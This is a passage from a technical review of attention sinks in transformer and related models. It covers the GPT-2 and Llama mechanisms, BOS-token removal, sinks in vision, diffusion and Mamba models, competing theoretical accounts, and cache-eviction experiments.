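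The paper reports that removing the sink token's value vector restores attention sinks even without any massive activations. This fits the proposed division of roles. Without massive activations, attending to the first token would mix its content into other tokens, but removing its value vector also prevents this, so the attention can return. A large residual vector is therefore not necessary for a high attention score.

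For pretrained pre-norm models, the evidence supports a limited version of the 2024 claim. Most sinks beyond the earliest layers depend on what early feed-forward layers write at the first token, and massive activations help make that token a stable target for queries. The ablations do not show that the sinks require activations in the thousands.

The DynamicTanh model developed more attention sinks than the baseline despite having no massive activations, so massive activations are not the cause of sinks in Transformers generally. It is also doubtful that massive activations require sinks, since the model that Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained only on long-context predictions had very large activations but few sinks.

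## Do all models build the sink in the same way?

Most of the mechanism described so far comes from Llama and similar models. GPT-2 has two parts that Llama lacks: a learned vector for each position, added to the token embeddings, and a learned constant, or bias, added to every query and key. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) shows that the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, relies heavily on both for its sink.

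### A preference shared by every query

With biases, a head's query is $q_t = W_Q x_t + b_Q$ and its key is $k_j = W_K x_j + b_K$. Leaving aside the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, the score has four terms:

$$q_t \cdot k_j = (W_Q x_t)\cdot(W_K x_j) + (W_Q x_t)\cdot b_K + b_Q\cdot(W_K x_j) + b_Q\cdot b_K .$$

The second and fourth terms are the same for every token $j$, so they cancel in the softmax. The first term compares the two tokens. The third depends only on token $j$:

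$$\Delta_j = b_Q\cdot(W_K x_j) = (W_K^{\top} b_Q)\cdot x_j .$$

This term changes token $j$'s score by the same amount whichever token is attending. Heads in this model have 64 dimensions, so the model divides scores by 8. Suppose $\Delta$ is 32 higher for the first token than for each of 29 others, and nothing else differs. The first token's score is then 4 higher, and it receives $e^4/(e^4+29)$, or 65%, of the attention.

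Ran-Milo and colleagues measured $\Delta$ in layers 4 to 11 of the 12-layer model, because sinks are weaker in the other layers. The values for the first position were much larger than those for all later positions, and clearly separated from them.

The first feed-forward layer is responsible for much of this difference. To estimate what it does with position alone, the researchers fed it the position embedding $p_i$ without any token:

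$$\text{EPE}_i = p_i + F_{\text{ffn}}^{(1)}(p_i).$$

The result is called the effective positional encoding. At the first position, its values in channels 138, 378 and 447 are each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. These are GPT-2's massive activations. The third term multiplies the token's state by the vector $W_K^{\top} b_Q$, which also tends to have its largest entries in these channels, so the product is large at the first position. At later positions, the key computed from the effective encoding mostly points away from the query bias.

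$\text{EPE}_i$ is an approximation, because the feed-forward layer in the real model is nonlinear and receives the token and position embeddings together. To check it, the researchers ran the layer on each token with and without its position embedding and took the difference between the two outputs. The median cosine similarity between this difference and $\text{EPE}_i$ was above 0.82 at every position and above 0.99 at the first. When they included the first layer's attention and normalisation, the median at the first position fell to 0.76.

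### Ten interventions on GPT-2

To test the circuit, Ran-Milo and colleagues took 300 texts of 40 tokens each, split equally among ordinary language, school mathematics and computer code. They measured how much attention the second half of each text gave to the first position, averaged over all heads in layers 4 to 11. If every token attended evenly to all tokens so far, the result would be about 0.034.

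| Intervention | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Query biases set to zero | 0.251 |
| First position embedding replaced with the second | 0.017 |
| Processed position signals swapped between positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Raw position embeddings swapped in the same way | 0.557 |
| Token embedding at the first position set to zero | 0.561 |
| All feed-forward layers skipped | 0.283 |
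| All position embeddings removed | 0.099 |
| Key weights for the three massive channels set to zero | 0.367 |
| Key weights for three random channels set to zero | 0.563 |

The sink depends on the position and barely on the token there. Replacing a single position embedding removes the sink, while deleting the token's embedding changes almost nothing.

The researchers made both swaps in the output of the first feed-forward layer. They rotated the component of the first position's vector along $\text{EPE}_1$ to the direction of $\text{EPE}_2$, keeping its length, and made the opposite change at position 2. Attention to the first position fell to the level of uniform attention, and they report that the sink moves with the signal. The swap of raw embeddings is a weaker control than the table suggests, because it exchanges only the component along the raw embedding. If that component is small,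 the swap changes little.

Ran-Milo and colleagues call each component necessary, which is too strong for some of the components. Without query biases, the first position still gets more than seven times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. Skipping every feed-forward layer leaves half of the sink, even though this disrupts the whole model. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that other components must contribute and leave these to later work. One candidate is the LayerNorm before each attention layer, which in GPT-2 adds a learned constant. The query matrix turns this constant into a second fixed part of every query, which zeroing $b_Q$ would not remove.

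The comparison with random channels is more convincing, because three random channels out of 768 make no difference to the sink, while the three massive ones account for about a third of it.

### No component is indispensable

Llama has no query bias, yet most of its heads have a sink. Ran-Milo and colleagues cite sinks in Transformers without feed-forward layers, and the attention-only model that Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained also had sinks. Gu and colleagues found sinks in models without position embeddings or any other positional encoding. If some models with sinks lack one or more of these parts, not all models can be using the GPT-2 circuit.

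Other models may still have substitutes for the missing parts. For example, if one channel of the rescaled residual stream has a value near 3 for all ordinary tokens, the query matrix adds about three times the corresponding column to every query, which has the same effect as a bias. Ran-Milo and colleagues mention this possibility and claim only that the particular weights they identified do not carry over to other models.

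Whether the mechanism is universal depends on how much detail we describe it in. In both GPT-2 and Llama, an early feed-forward layer writes very large values into a few channels of the first token, and later heads have queries that match the resulting key. The models differ in how they distinguish the first token from the others. GPT-2 uses a position embedding, while Llama uses the causal mask, which keeps information from other tokens out of the first token's state. GPT-2 has the same mask, but its attention to the first position drops to 0.099 without position embeddings, so the mask alone contributes little to the sink in this model.

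Mixture-of-experts models vary this pattern. According to Su and colleagues, when the router in these models processes a sink token, it consistently gives high scores to the "super experts" that produce the large values.

The location of the sink can change too. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu and colleagues trained models in which the first five tokens could all attend to one another. Sinks formed among these five tokens, not just on the first. None of the five attends only to itself, so the explanation for Llama does not apply in its simple form.

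Ran-Milo and colleagues suggest that training reliably produces a sink, by one mechanism or another, because the model's computation requires one. The variety of mechanisms is consistent with this explanation, but the paper also cites reports of architectures with little or no sink, and its experiments do not test what the sink is for.

### Llama and Mistral without the BOS token

Llama and Mistral are much more alike than Llama and GPT-2, but they respond very differently when researchers remove the BOS token. Peng and colleagues found that Llama rebuilds the sink within two layers on whatever token comes first, whereas the sink rate in Mistral 7B falls from 87.5% to 1.9%.

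When Peng and colleagues removed the BOS token, Mistral's sink disappeared, but its predictions on texts of up to 64 tokens did not get worse. Its loss fell from 2.44 to 2.39, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 2.66 to 2.79.

Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to sliding-window attention, in which each token can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. In a text longer than the window, later tokens cannot attend to the first position. A sink there would be less useful to a model trained this way, and Peng and colleagues propose that Mistral came to depend on the BOS embedding instead. They also cite models that alternate between sliding-window and full attention, where only the full-attention layers have a sink on the first position.

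This explanation remains a hypothesis, because Peng and colleagues did not train two models that differ only in the window. It is also incomplete, because if the BOS token always comes first, it leaves the window together with the first position. The window alone therefore doesn't explain why a model would rely on one rather than the other.

Differences between versions of Mistral 7B make the hypothesis less likely. Mistral AI used a sliding window in the first version and dropped it in version 0.2. Peng and colleagues tested version 0.3, and Kiya and colleagues found a similar collapse in the same version. Gu and colleagues measured a sink rate of 75% on random tokens in an earlier Mistral 7B, apparently the first version. If no BOS token preceded those tokens, the first version could form a sink on an ordinary first token despite its sliding window, while version 0.3, which has no such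 window, could not.

Barbero and colleagues pretrained their own models and offer a different explanation. Sinks formed regardless of how they handled the BOS token in training. But models that had always seen it at the first position lost the sink when the token was removed, whereas models trained without it formed a sink on whatever token came first. Google's Gemma 7B also seems to depend on the BOS token, since removing it spreads attention much more evenly in the heads they plot.

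Llama is a problem for this account if, as Peng and colleagues say, it too always had the BOS token first in training. A difference in how Llama's and Mistral's training text was prepared could resolve the conflict. Developers commonly join documents end to end and cut the result into pieces of equal length, so a piece can begin in the middle of a sentence. A model trained on many such pieces would have to build its sink on ordinary first tokens, while one trained on pieces that all start with BOS would not. Nobody has yet shown that the two models differ in this way.

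### Background patches and registers

A vision Transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Every patch can attend to every other, so the first is not the only one visible to all, as it would be under a causal mask.

Su and colleagues report that sinks in these models usually fall on patches of plain background, often near the edge of the image. These patches have very large activations, fairly stable across images, and small value vectors. Apart from their location, they closely match the sinks in language models. The mark must come from something other than position, because no patch position is always background. The model probably selects these patches for their lack of content.

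Researchers can move such a sink by adding register tokens, which are extra learned tokens that represent no part of the image. When a vision model trains with registers, they take over the attention and the large activations from the background patches. Su and colleagues point out that this moves the sink without removing it. A later method has much the same effect without retraining. It takes the large activations that the responsible neurons produce and shifts them to an extra, untrained token. The large activations therefore seem to matter more than anything the model has learned about the token that carries them.

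Models that combine images and text inherit the BOS sink from their language model and also have sinks on uninformative image patches. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites Choi and colleagues, who divide the patch sinks into those present in the vision encoder's output and those that emerge only in the language model's layers.

### Stable Diffusion 3

Stable Diffusion 3 generates an image from a text prompt by removing noise in many steps. Image patches and prompt tokens form one sequence, again without a causal mask. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, identified the position that received the most attention in each head at each step. It was the first position in the sequence less than 0.2% of the time. The sinks were mostly in a narrow range near the start of the encoded prompt, which comes after the image patches.

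Attention was most concentrated in layer 12, where the top position received 9.5% on average. This is about 400 times an even share, since the sequence has more than 4,200 positions, but it is far below the 30% threshold for a sink in most of the language-model studies.

Wu and Summa then removed the top position in layer 12 from every head and generated images for 553 prompts. A standard measure of how well an image matches its prompt changed by −0.0005, which they could not distinguish from zero. Removing the top five positions slightly lowered a measure trained on human preferences, by 0.0020. The images changed about six times as much as when the researchers removed the same number of random positions. The sinks therefore affect what the image looks like, but the model does not need them to follow the prompt.

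These positions may not be sinks in the strict sense, because Su and colleagues' definition excludes positions that hold meaningful words. Wu and Summa have not yet determined whether these positions hold padding, markers or meaningful words.

### First tokens in Mamba

Mamba is a state-space model, which has no attention layers. It reads a text from left to right and updates a fixed-size state at each token. In simplified form, one channel of the state follows

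$$h_t = e^{-a\Delta_t}\,h_{t-1} + \Delta_t\,B_t\,x_t ,$$

where $a$ is a positive constant, $B_t$ depends on the token and $\Delta_t$ is now a gate. A large gate erases much of the old state and writes the current token strongly, while a small one leaves the state almost unchanged.

By following each token's contribution through these updates, one can calculate how much token $j$ influences the output at $t$. This "hidden attention" contains the factor

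$$\Delta_j\; e^{-a\sum_{k=j+1}^{t}\Delta_k}.$$

The hidden weights can be negative and need not sum to one. The factor also shrinks with every token in between. With $a = 1$ and 63 later tokens, 53% of the first token's contribution remains if the gate is 0.01 at each of them, and 0.2% remains if it is 0.1.

Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, prove that in an idealised Mamba model, the vectors of nearly all later tokens converge to the first token's vector or its exact opposite. The proof treats depth as continuous and assumes, among other things, that all channels share the same gate. They also measured hidden attention in a sample of 200 of the 4,096 channels in each layer of Falcon-Mamba-7B, using an adapted sink rate with the usual threshold of 0.3. The first token's score rose with depth and dominated in the last layers.

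The measurement is evidence that the first token has a strong influence in this model. But the theorem predicts that later tokens become copies of the first token or its opposite, which is different from an attention sink. In Llama, heads can give the first token most of their attention, but its value vector is small, so it adds almost nothing to their output.

Nguyen and colleagues describe their measurement as the first observation of the phenomenon in state-space models. Jiang and Zhang (2026) had reported a related effect, the "state sink", in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*. They found that the gate in several Mamba models is unusually large at the BOS token and at newlines. They consider this mechanism distinct from an attention sink because Mamba doesn't have to divide a fixed total among tokens. A large gate also makes the model write more of the current token into its state, which is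 nearly the opposite of attending to a token that contributes little.

Researchers do not agree on how to measure the state sink either. Jiang and Zhang compared the units selected by their gate measure with those selected by four other measures. They predicted an overlap above 0.4 (1 means identical sets) but found 0.07 to 0.15, where chance would give about 0.05.

Their ablations of Mamba-2, where the channels of a head share one gate, did not identify a unique circuit. Two sets of 254 heads with only 13 in common had similarly large effects on predictions just after the BOS token. Changing the gate signal in the selected heads changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, whereas suppressing the heads' output changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The heads therefore affect these predictions, but the large gate for which they were selected may not be the reason.

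Hybrid models allow a closer comparison because they combine full softmax attention with layers that, like Mamba's, carry a running state. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* traces activations for "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." through models with different shares of full attention. Massive activations appear mainly on "Summer" and the first period, the same kinds of token as in Llama 2 7B. When full-attention layers are rare, the activations spike separately just before each of those layers. As the share of full attention rises, the spikes merge and approach the long plateau of an ordinary Transformer. This is a single eight-token example, but it links massive activations to softmax attention more directly than comparing Llama with Mamba does.

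## Why would training favour a sink?

GPT-2 and Llama produce the sink with different components, so training probably favours it because of something the models share. Both use softmax attention, in which each head's weights must sum to one at every token, even when the head has nothing useful to add. The oldest explanation of the sink is based on this constraint.

### A way for a head to do nothing

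An induction head has nothing to copy at a token that has not occurred before. It still adds a weighted average of value vectors to the residual stream, which can disturb an already good prediction. The damage stays small if most of the weight falls on a token with a short value vector. For example, if 95% of the weight goes to a token whose value vector has length 0.5, and the rest to tokens whose value vectors have length 10, the average has a length of at most 0.98.

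*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) credits this "no-op" hypothesis to Bondarenko and colleagues (2023). According to Shi and colleagues, Miller (2023) and Bondarenko and colleagues both proposed changes to the attention mechanism that reduce sinks.

Guo and colleagues studied how a head comes to behave this way in an artificial task with 64 characters. After most characters, the next one depends only on the current character, with fixed probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. The three most frequent characters, "t", "e" and the space, are triggers. After a trigger, the next character repeats the one before the trigger, so "h" follows "he".

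Guo and colleagues trained a model with one attention head and one feed-forward layer. At trigger characters, the head attended to the preceding character. At the other 61 characters, it attended mostly to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which had the shortest value vector. When they zeroed the head's output, predictions after trigger characters became worse than random guesses, but predictions after the other characters did not get worse. They call the head active at triggers and dormant elsewhere.

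### How the sink and its short value vector reinforce each other

To explain why training leads there, Guo and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which the feed-forward layer already predicts ordinary characters perfectly. Let $a$ be the score that the BOS token receives from ordinary character $v$, and $b_k$ what its value vector adds to the logit of character $k$. There are $M$ other tokens in the text, all with a score of 0. Copies of character $k$ among them contribute $m_k$ in total. The logit of $k$ is then

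$$\log p_{vk} + \frac{e^{a}\,b_k + m_k}{e^{a}+M},$$

where $p_{vk}$ is the correct probability. The fraction is the head's contribution, and it can only do harm unless it is the same for every $k$.

If the BOS token's value vector has no effect on the prediction, raising $a$ shrinks the harmful part. Guo and colleagues prove that $a$ then grows as $\tfrac12\ln t$ plus a bounded remainder, where $t$ is training time, so $e^a$ grows roughly with the square root of $t$. With 20 other tokens and $e^a = 100$, the BOS token gets 83% of the attention. Training a hundred times as long would raise $e^a$ to about 1,000 and the share to 98%.

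Training also changes the value vector. When $a$ is large, the head adds nearly all of $b$ to every ordinary prediction, so training removes whatever part of $b$ affects the result. Only a constant shared by all logits remains, because it doesn't change the softmax output. If $b$ starts with random entries, its length falls to about $1/\sqrt{64}$, or an eighth, of the original. A short value vector makes more attention to the BOS token worthwhile, which in turn keeps the vector short. In the trained one-layer model, attention to the BOS token kept rising and the value vector kept shrinking long after the loss had almost reached its minimum at around 1,000 steps.

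The same theorem shows that the simplified model does not need a sink. If

$$b_k = c - e^{-a}\,m_k$$

for some constant $c$, the fraction is the same for every $k$, whatever the value of $a$. The BOS token's value vector then cancels the other tokens' contributions. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this, but observe that trained models end up with a large $a$ anyway. A likely reason is that the analysis treats the counts of each character as fixed. In real text they change constantly, and no single value vector could cancel them all.

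### Dormant heads in language models

Guo and colleagues found a similar head in a middle layer of Llama 2 7B. It attends mostly to the first token on Wikipedia articles, and to many different tokens on computer code from GitHub. The no-op account predicts that removing a head will be harmless wherever it has a sink. When they zeroed this head's output, the loss rose considerably on code and hardly at all on Wikipedia. This matches the prediction, but the result comes from a single head, which they chose because its trigger was easy to describe.

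Barbero and colleagues describe an even simpler case in the first layer of Gemma 7B. One head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the BOS token. In the example they plot, the BOS token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

Published training snapshots of OLMo 7B provide evidence about the dynamics. In one late layer, average attention to the first token and the periods of a short prompt quickly rose above 90%. These tokens' value vectors shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as mutual reinforcement predicts. Guo and colleagues consider the evidence for logarithmic growth of the scores in OLMo inconclusive.

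### When softmax cannot avoid a sink

A training history cannot show whether a model could have done the same job without a sink. Yuval Ran-Milo, who also led the GPT-2 study, proves that for one task it could not. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, considers a sequence with a BOS token, one trigger token at a random position $j$, and random content everywhere except in the BOS token. The correct output is

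$$y_j = \frac{1}{j-1}\sum_{k=2}^{j} x_k$$

at the trigger and zero at every other position. The head must average everything after the BOS token once, and otherwise do nothing.

The theorem concerns a single softmax head. For any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero, there is an error level below which the head must satisfy

$$\alpha_{i1} \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

at all non-trigger positions $i$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. In other words, a head that solves the task almost perfectly must give the BOS token almost all of its attention whenever it should be idle.

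The proof starts with the BOS token, which can attend only to itself. Its output must be zero, so its value vector must be near zero. At position 2, the only other contribution comes from the token's own value vector, so if that token is not a trigger, either its weight or its value vector must be near zero. The argument extends to longer sequences because extra tokens can only lower the weight on those already present. If the head avoided a sink by mapping many ordinary tokens to near-zero values, it could no longer distinguish them at the trigger, where the correct average depends on them. Only the BOS token can safely have a near-zero value, so it has to receive the attention.

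Ran-Milo also constructs a head that solves the task without a sink by replacing the softmax with a ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and does not force the weights to sum to one. Models trained on sequences of 16 tokens differed in the same way. When idle, the softmax model put nearly all its attention on the BOS token, while the ReLU model put almost none there.

The theorem does not hold for layers with two or more heads. Let head A always spread its attention evenly over the tokens after BOS. Head B does the same but with its output negated, except at the trigger, where it attends to BOS. The two outputs cancel at every idle position, and at the trigger only A's average remains. Neither head has a sink when idle, so softmax alone does not force one.

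For deeper models, Ran-Milo proves only that at least one layer must have a sink at some non-trigger position. The proof covers stacks of single-head attention layers without feed-forward layers or residual connections. This result is much weaker than the pattern observed in Llama, where most heads have a sink. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, one head in the last layer gave the BOS token almost no attention.

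### A brake on over-mixing

The no-op account describes one head at a time. Barbero and colleagues ask what happens when dozens of layers average the same tokens. Suppose every token attends evenly to all tokens, each head copies what it reads unchanged, and two tokens have values of 1.5 and 0.5. Their average is 1, and adding it to the residual stream in the first layer raises the values to 2.5 and 1.5. The gap is still 1, but the average has doubled to 2. After ten layers, the gap relative to the average has shrunk by a factor of 1,024. If a sink with a value of zero takes 90% of the attention, each layer adds only a tenth of the average, and the relative gap shrinks by a factor of only 2.6 over the same ten layers.

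Real models have feed-forward layers and normalisation, and their heads do not attend evenly, so tokens don't become alike this quickly. Barbero and colleagues therefore study how much a small change in token $s$ can affect token $t$ after $L$ layers. They prove a bound of the form

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_t^{(L)}}{\partial x_s^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } s \to t}\; \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \bar\alpha^{(\ell)}_{k_\ell k_{\ell-1}} .$$

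A path is a sequence of tokens $k_0 = s, k_1, \dots, k_L = t$, one per layer. The factor $\bar\alpha$ is the attention between successive tokens, summed over heads, plus a constant when the path stays on the same token. $C$ limits how much one layer can amplify a change.

If a sink reduces all other attention weights to a tenth of their size, a path that moves between tokens three times carries a thousandth as much of the effect of a change in one token. A change in a later token cannot spread through the first token, because the causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting the first. But the result is only an upper limit on the change's effect, and the proof assumes that the change does not alter attention patterns.

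Barbero and colleagues looked for this effect in Gemma 7B by replacing "greatest" with "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare. They measured how much the swap changed each token's state in each layer. The change stayed small with the BOS token in place but spread much further without it.

This comparison is seriously confounded because Gemma depends on the BOS token for its sink, and Barbero and colleagues found that removing the token can break such a model. In their own 120-million-parameter models, trained with BOS always at the first position, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A model that fails this badly may spread a change for reasons unrelated to mixing.

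The perturbation test would be better run on another of their models. They trained it with a BOS token at the start of each document and let tokens attend only within their own document. Removing BOS lowered this model's sink rate from 83% to 50% but raised its loss only from 2.67 to 2.68, so the test would compare stronger and weaker sinks in a model that still works.

### Do longer contexts and larger models need stronger sinks?

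The over-mixing account predicts more sinks in models with more layers or longer training texts. Barbero and colleagues trained the 120-million-parameter models on texts of 128 to 2,048 tokens, using 5 billion tokens in total for each model. Sinks were almost absent when the training texts were 128 tokens long and became much more common as the texts got longer, while the validation losses were similar. Barbero and colleagues measured sinks in every model on the first 64 tokens of the same texts, so the length of the test texts cannot explain the difference.

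Sinks are nearly absent at 128 tokens, which the no-op account doesn't easily explain, since heads presumably need to be idle in short texts too. But the over-mixing account is hard to reconcile with a result from Shangwen Sun and colleagues, who found far fewer sinks in a model trained only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of context. If long contexts created the need for sinks, this model should have had more of them than the standard one.

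Sinks become more common with model size in the Llama 3.1 family, as the account predicts. The 405B model has 126 layers and the 8B model has 32, but the larger model also has wider layers and 16 times as many heads, so depth may not be the cause. The no-op account would also predict more sinks in the larger model, because with more specialised heads, more would be idle on any given text.

Sinks do not require depth, because the one-layer models of Guo and colleagues and of Ran-Milo developed them. Over-mixing across layers may still strengthen sinks in deep models.

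### An implicit bias term

Llama's attention layers lack the learned biases that GPT-2 adds to its queries and keys. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) reports that Mingjie Sun et al. and Gu et al. both explain sinks as a substitute for these missing parameters. Shangwen Sun et al. likewise describe the nearly constant state of a spike token as an implicit parameter.

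"Bias" can mean two different things here. To separate them, we can write a head's output as

$$z_t = \alpha_{t1}\,v_1 + (1-\alpha_{t1})\,\tilde z_t ,$$

where $\tilde z_t$ is what the head would output if the first token were absent. If $v_1$ is not zero and $\alpha_{t1}$ is about the same for every token, the first term adds a constant vector to the residual stream. This is a bias in the value. With a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of (0.5, 0), for example, the head adds (0.3, 0) everywhere.

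If $v_1$ is zero, the first token only scales down the rest of the output, by

$$1-\alpha_{t1} = \frac{S_t}{e^{s_{t1}} + S_t}, \qquad S_t = \sum_{j=2}^{t} e^{s_{tj}} .$$

The head behaves as if the first token were missing and the softmax had an extra term in its denominator. Shi and colleagues attribute this version of the explanation to Gu and colleagues, who describe sinks as key biases that carry no information. This is the no-op account restated, because an idle head needs a key that draws attention without contributing a value.

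A token with a constant score can still receive a varying weight, because a close match elsewhere in the text can take most of the attention. The bias in the key therefore acts as a threshold that another token's score must exceed to make the head active.

Measurements in OLMo fit this description. Guo and colleagues added 128 different test tokens to the end of a prompt, one at a time, and recorded each test token's scores for the earlier tokens in one layer. The scores for the first token and the periods varied much less than those for other tokens.

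The idea that the sink supplies a constant bias in the value is easier to refute, because it predicts that the sink contributes nearly the same vector on every text. The dormant head in Llama 2 7B does not fit this prediction, since its attention to the first token is high on prose and low on code. Zhang and colleagues add that many sinks in the middle of a text depend on the text's content, which a fixed parameter cannot explain.

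### Catch, tag and release

Zhang and colleagues propose that some of these later sinks mark the tokens that attend to them. In their "catch, tag, release" mechanism, a sink draws the attention of a group of tokens, its value vector adds the same tag to each, and a later layer uses the tag to find the group again.

They illustrate it with a two-layer attention model that has to average only the numbers after a separator. Each token has one channel for its number and one for its tag. A number starts with a tag of −1 and the separator with a large negative tag, here −10. The first layer computes scores as dot products of the token vectors, and each token's value vector is its own tag with the sign reversed. For the sequence 0.5, 0.9, separator, 0.2, 0.4, this gives approximately:

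| Token | Tag at the start | Added by the first layer | Tag afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Separator | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −1 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.4 | −1 | 10 | 9 |

The last two numbers give the separator a score of 10 and all other tokens a score of about 1, so more than 99.9% of their attention goes to it. The second layer attends only to tokens with a large tag and returns 0.3, the average of 0.2 and 0.4.

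Zhang and colleagues prove that particular weights solve this averaging task using the mechanism as the separator's tag grows without limit. Their theorem does not rule out other solutions, so it does not establish their claim that such tasks require the mechanism.

They also looked for tagging in Microsoft's language model Phi-3 Medium. In an early head with two sinks, the outputs formed two groups according to which sink each token attended to. A similar grouping appeared in the residual stream many layers later. This shows that the tag persists, but not that later layers use it.

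If sinks help a model tell parts of a text apart, destroying them should impair tasks that depend on this ability. Zhang and colleagues compared methods that compress Phi-3 Medium by half, one of which preserved sinks that the others lost. The compressed models did about equally well on exam questions when given no examples, but the model with preserved sinks improved more when examples were added. Compression alters weights throughout the model, so the sinks may not be the cause of this larger improvement.

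A later version of the study, *Attention Sinks* (NeurIPS 2025), reports that the tags carry meaning, such as whether a statement is true. The evidence comes from probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from a model's internal state. Probes can detect information that the model never uses.

Tagging is compatible with the view that sinks carry no information, because the sink token itself does not have to hold any. A BOS token has the same value vector in every text, but it can still produce an informative tag if tokens in true statements give it 90% of a head's attention and tokens in false statements give it 60%. The information is then in the attention weights. The value vector must be large enough for later layers to detect the difference, so a head cannot tag tokens strongly through a sink whose value is near zero.

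Zhang and colleagues suggest that the no-op and bias accounts describe the sink on the first token, while tagging describes the sinks that appear later. This division fits the short value vectors measured at the first position. In OLMo, however, the periods also have short value vectors, so not every later sink can be a strong source of tags.

### Compression in the middle layers

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* connects sinks to the earlier finding that, in middle layers, the states of all tokens in a text vary along surprisingly few directions. Researchers measure this by stacking the token vectors into a matrix and calculating what share of the total squared length lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The entropy of these shares is low when a few directions dominate.

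Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that a single very long vector is enough to cause this. Let $c$ be the squared length of the BOS vector divided by the summed squared lengths of all the others, and let $a$, between 0 and 1, measure how closely the others align with it. The largest share $p_1$ then satisfies

$$p_1 \ge \frac{c+a}{c+1}.$$

Suppose the BOS vector has length 2,000 and 99 other tokens have length 20. Then $c$ is about 101, and at least 99% of the total squared length lies along one direction, even if no other vector points that way. The entropy is at most 0.14 bits, compared with 6.6 bits for 100 equal shares.

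In six models with up to 8 billion parameters, entropy fell and sinks appeared in the layers where the BOS vector became long. In two Pythia models, all three changes emerged together after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. Preventing the BOS vector from becoming long in Llama 3 8B kept the entropy at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of letting it drop to 0.02.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that models mix information broadly in early layers, compress it in middle layers while sinks limit further mixing, and refine individual predictions in late layers. As evidence, they report that simple classifiers work best on states from 25 to 75% of a model's depth, while next-token prediction keeps improving until the last layer.

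The theorem does not show that ordinary tokens become compressed. In the example, the other 99 vectors could be perpendicular to one another, and the entropy would still be tiny because one row of the matrix outweighs the rest. RMSNorm also removes this imbalance from the next layer's input, since it rescales each token separately. To show that the model compresses its information about a text, one would have to leave the BOS token out of the matrix and find that the entropy of the rest still falls.

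Sinks can also form without such a long vector, which counts against the account as an explanation of sinks. Guo and colleagues trained a three-layer model on their character task with a simpler optimiser than usual. It still developed sinks, but the BOS token's residual vector no longer became unusually long. Shangwen Sun and colleagues likewise obtained many sinks without massive activations when they replaced RMSNorm.

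### Which accounts can be true together?

The accounts differ in what they require:

| Account | Sink's value vector | Could it explain a sink in a one-layer model? | Does it need one very long residual vector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-op, or bias in the key | Near zero | Yes | No |
| Brake on over-mixing | Near zero | Only if the text is long | No |
| Bias in the value | Not zero | Yes | No |
| Tagging | Not zero | No, a later layer must read the tag | No |
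| Compression | Not specified | No | Yes |

If the no-op account is right about a given head and sink, the head does not use that sink for strong tagging or to add a substantial bias through its value. But different heads can use sinks differently, and one head might use the first token as a no-op and a later separator to tag a sentence.

The no-op and over-mixing accounts are compatible and hard to tell apart, because an idle head also does no mixing. Barbero and colleagues call the apostrophe head's sink an approximate no-op, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe sinks in middle layers the same way. The accounts differ on why being idle helps. Under the no-op account, the head's output would make the current prediction worse, whereas under the over-mixing account the benefit also depends on what many later layers would do with the mixed result.

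### From an effect to a reason

Training produces side effects as well as useful features, so Barbero and colleagues cannot conclude that sinks must be useful just because they are widespread and emerge without anyone designing them in. Massive activations may partly be a side effect, if Chen and colleagues are right that they grow because sinks concentrate gradients on one token. The low entropy would then follow mathematically from this growth, whether or not it benefits the model.

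Gradient descent changes each weight according to how the change would affect the loss at that step. An explanation of why training favours sinks therefore has to show that attending more to the first token lowers the loss, or accompanies something that does. Guo and colleagues derive a gradient that favours attention to the first token, starting from an idle head's unwanted output. Nobody has derived one from over-mixing, tagging or compression in a trained language model.

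The no-op account thus has the best support as an explanation of what training favours, but its derivation uses a toy model in which the feed-forward layer already makes perfect predictions. In a real model, most heads develop while the rest of the network is still learning. Ran-Milo's proof does not cover this period either, because it describes models that already solve the task. In one model that Ran-Milo trained, with two layers of two heads, all four heads formed strong sinks. The theorem does not require this, so the explanation has to come from how training reaches one possible solution rather than another.

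## What happens when sinks are removed or replaced?

If a sink only gives idle heads somewhere to put their attention, any other way of keeping those heads idle should work equally well. But if later layers depend on what the sink writes, a replacement that writes nothing should make the model worse. Researchers have tested these predictions by removing sinks from trained models and by training new models with an alternative to sinks.

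### Dropping the first tokens from memory

A model that generates text caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with the text, and an obvious way to limit it is to keep only the most recent tokens. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that predictions collapse once the first tokens leave the cache.

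"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" reports a test of Llama 2 13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. With only the last 1,024 tokens in the cache, the model's perplexity was 5,158. With the first four tokens and the last 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the model needed some tokens from the start of the text, but they didn't have to be the original ones.

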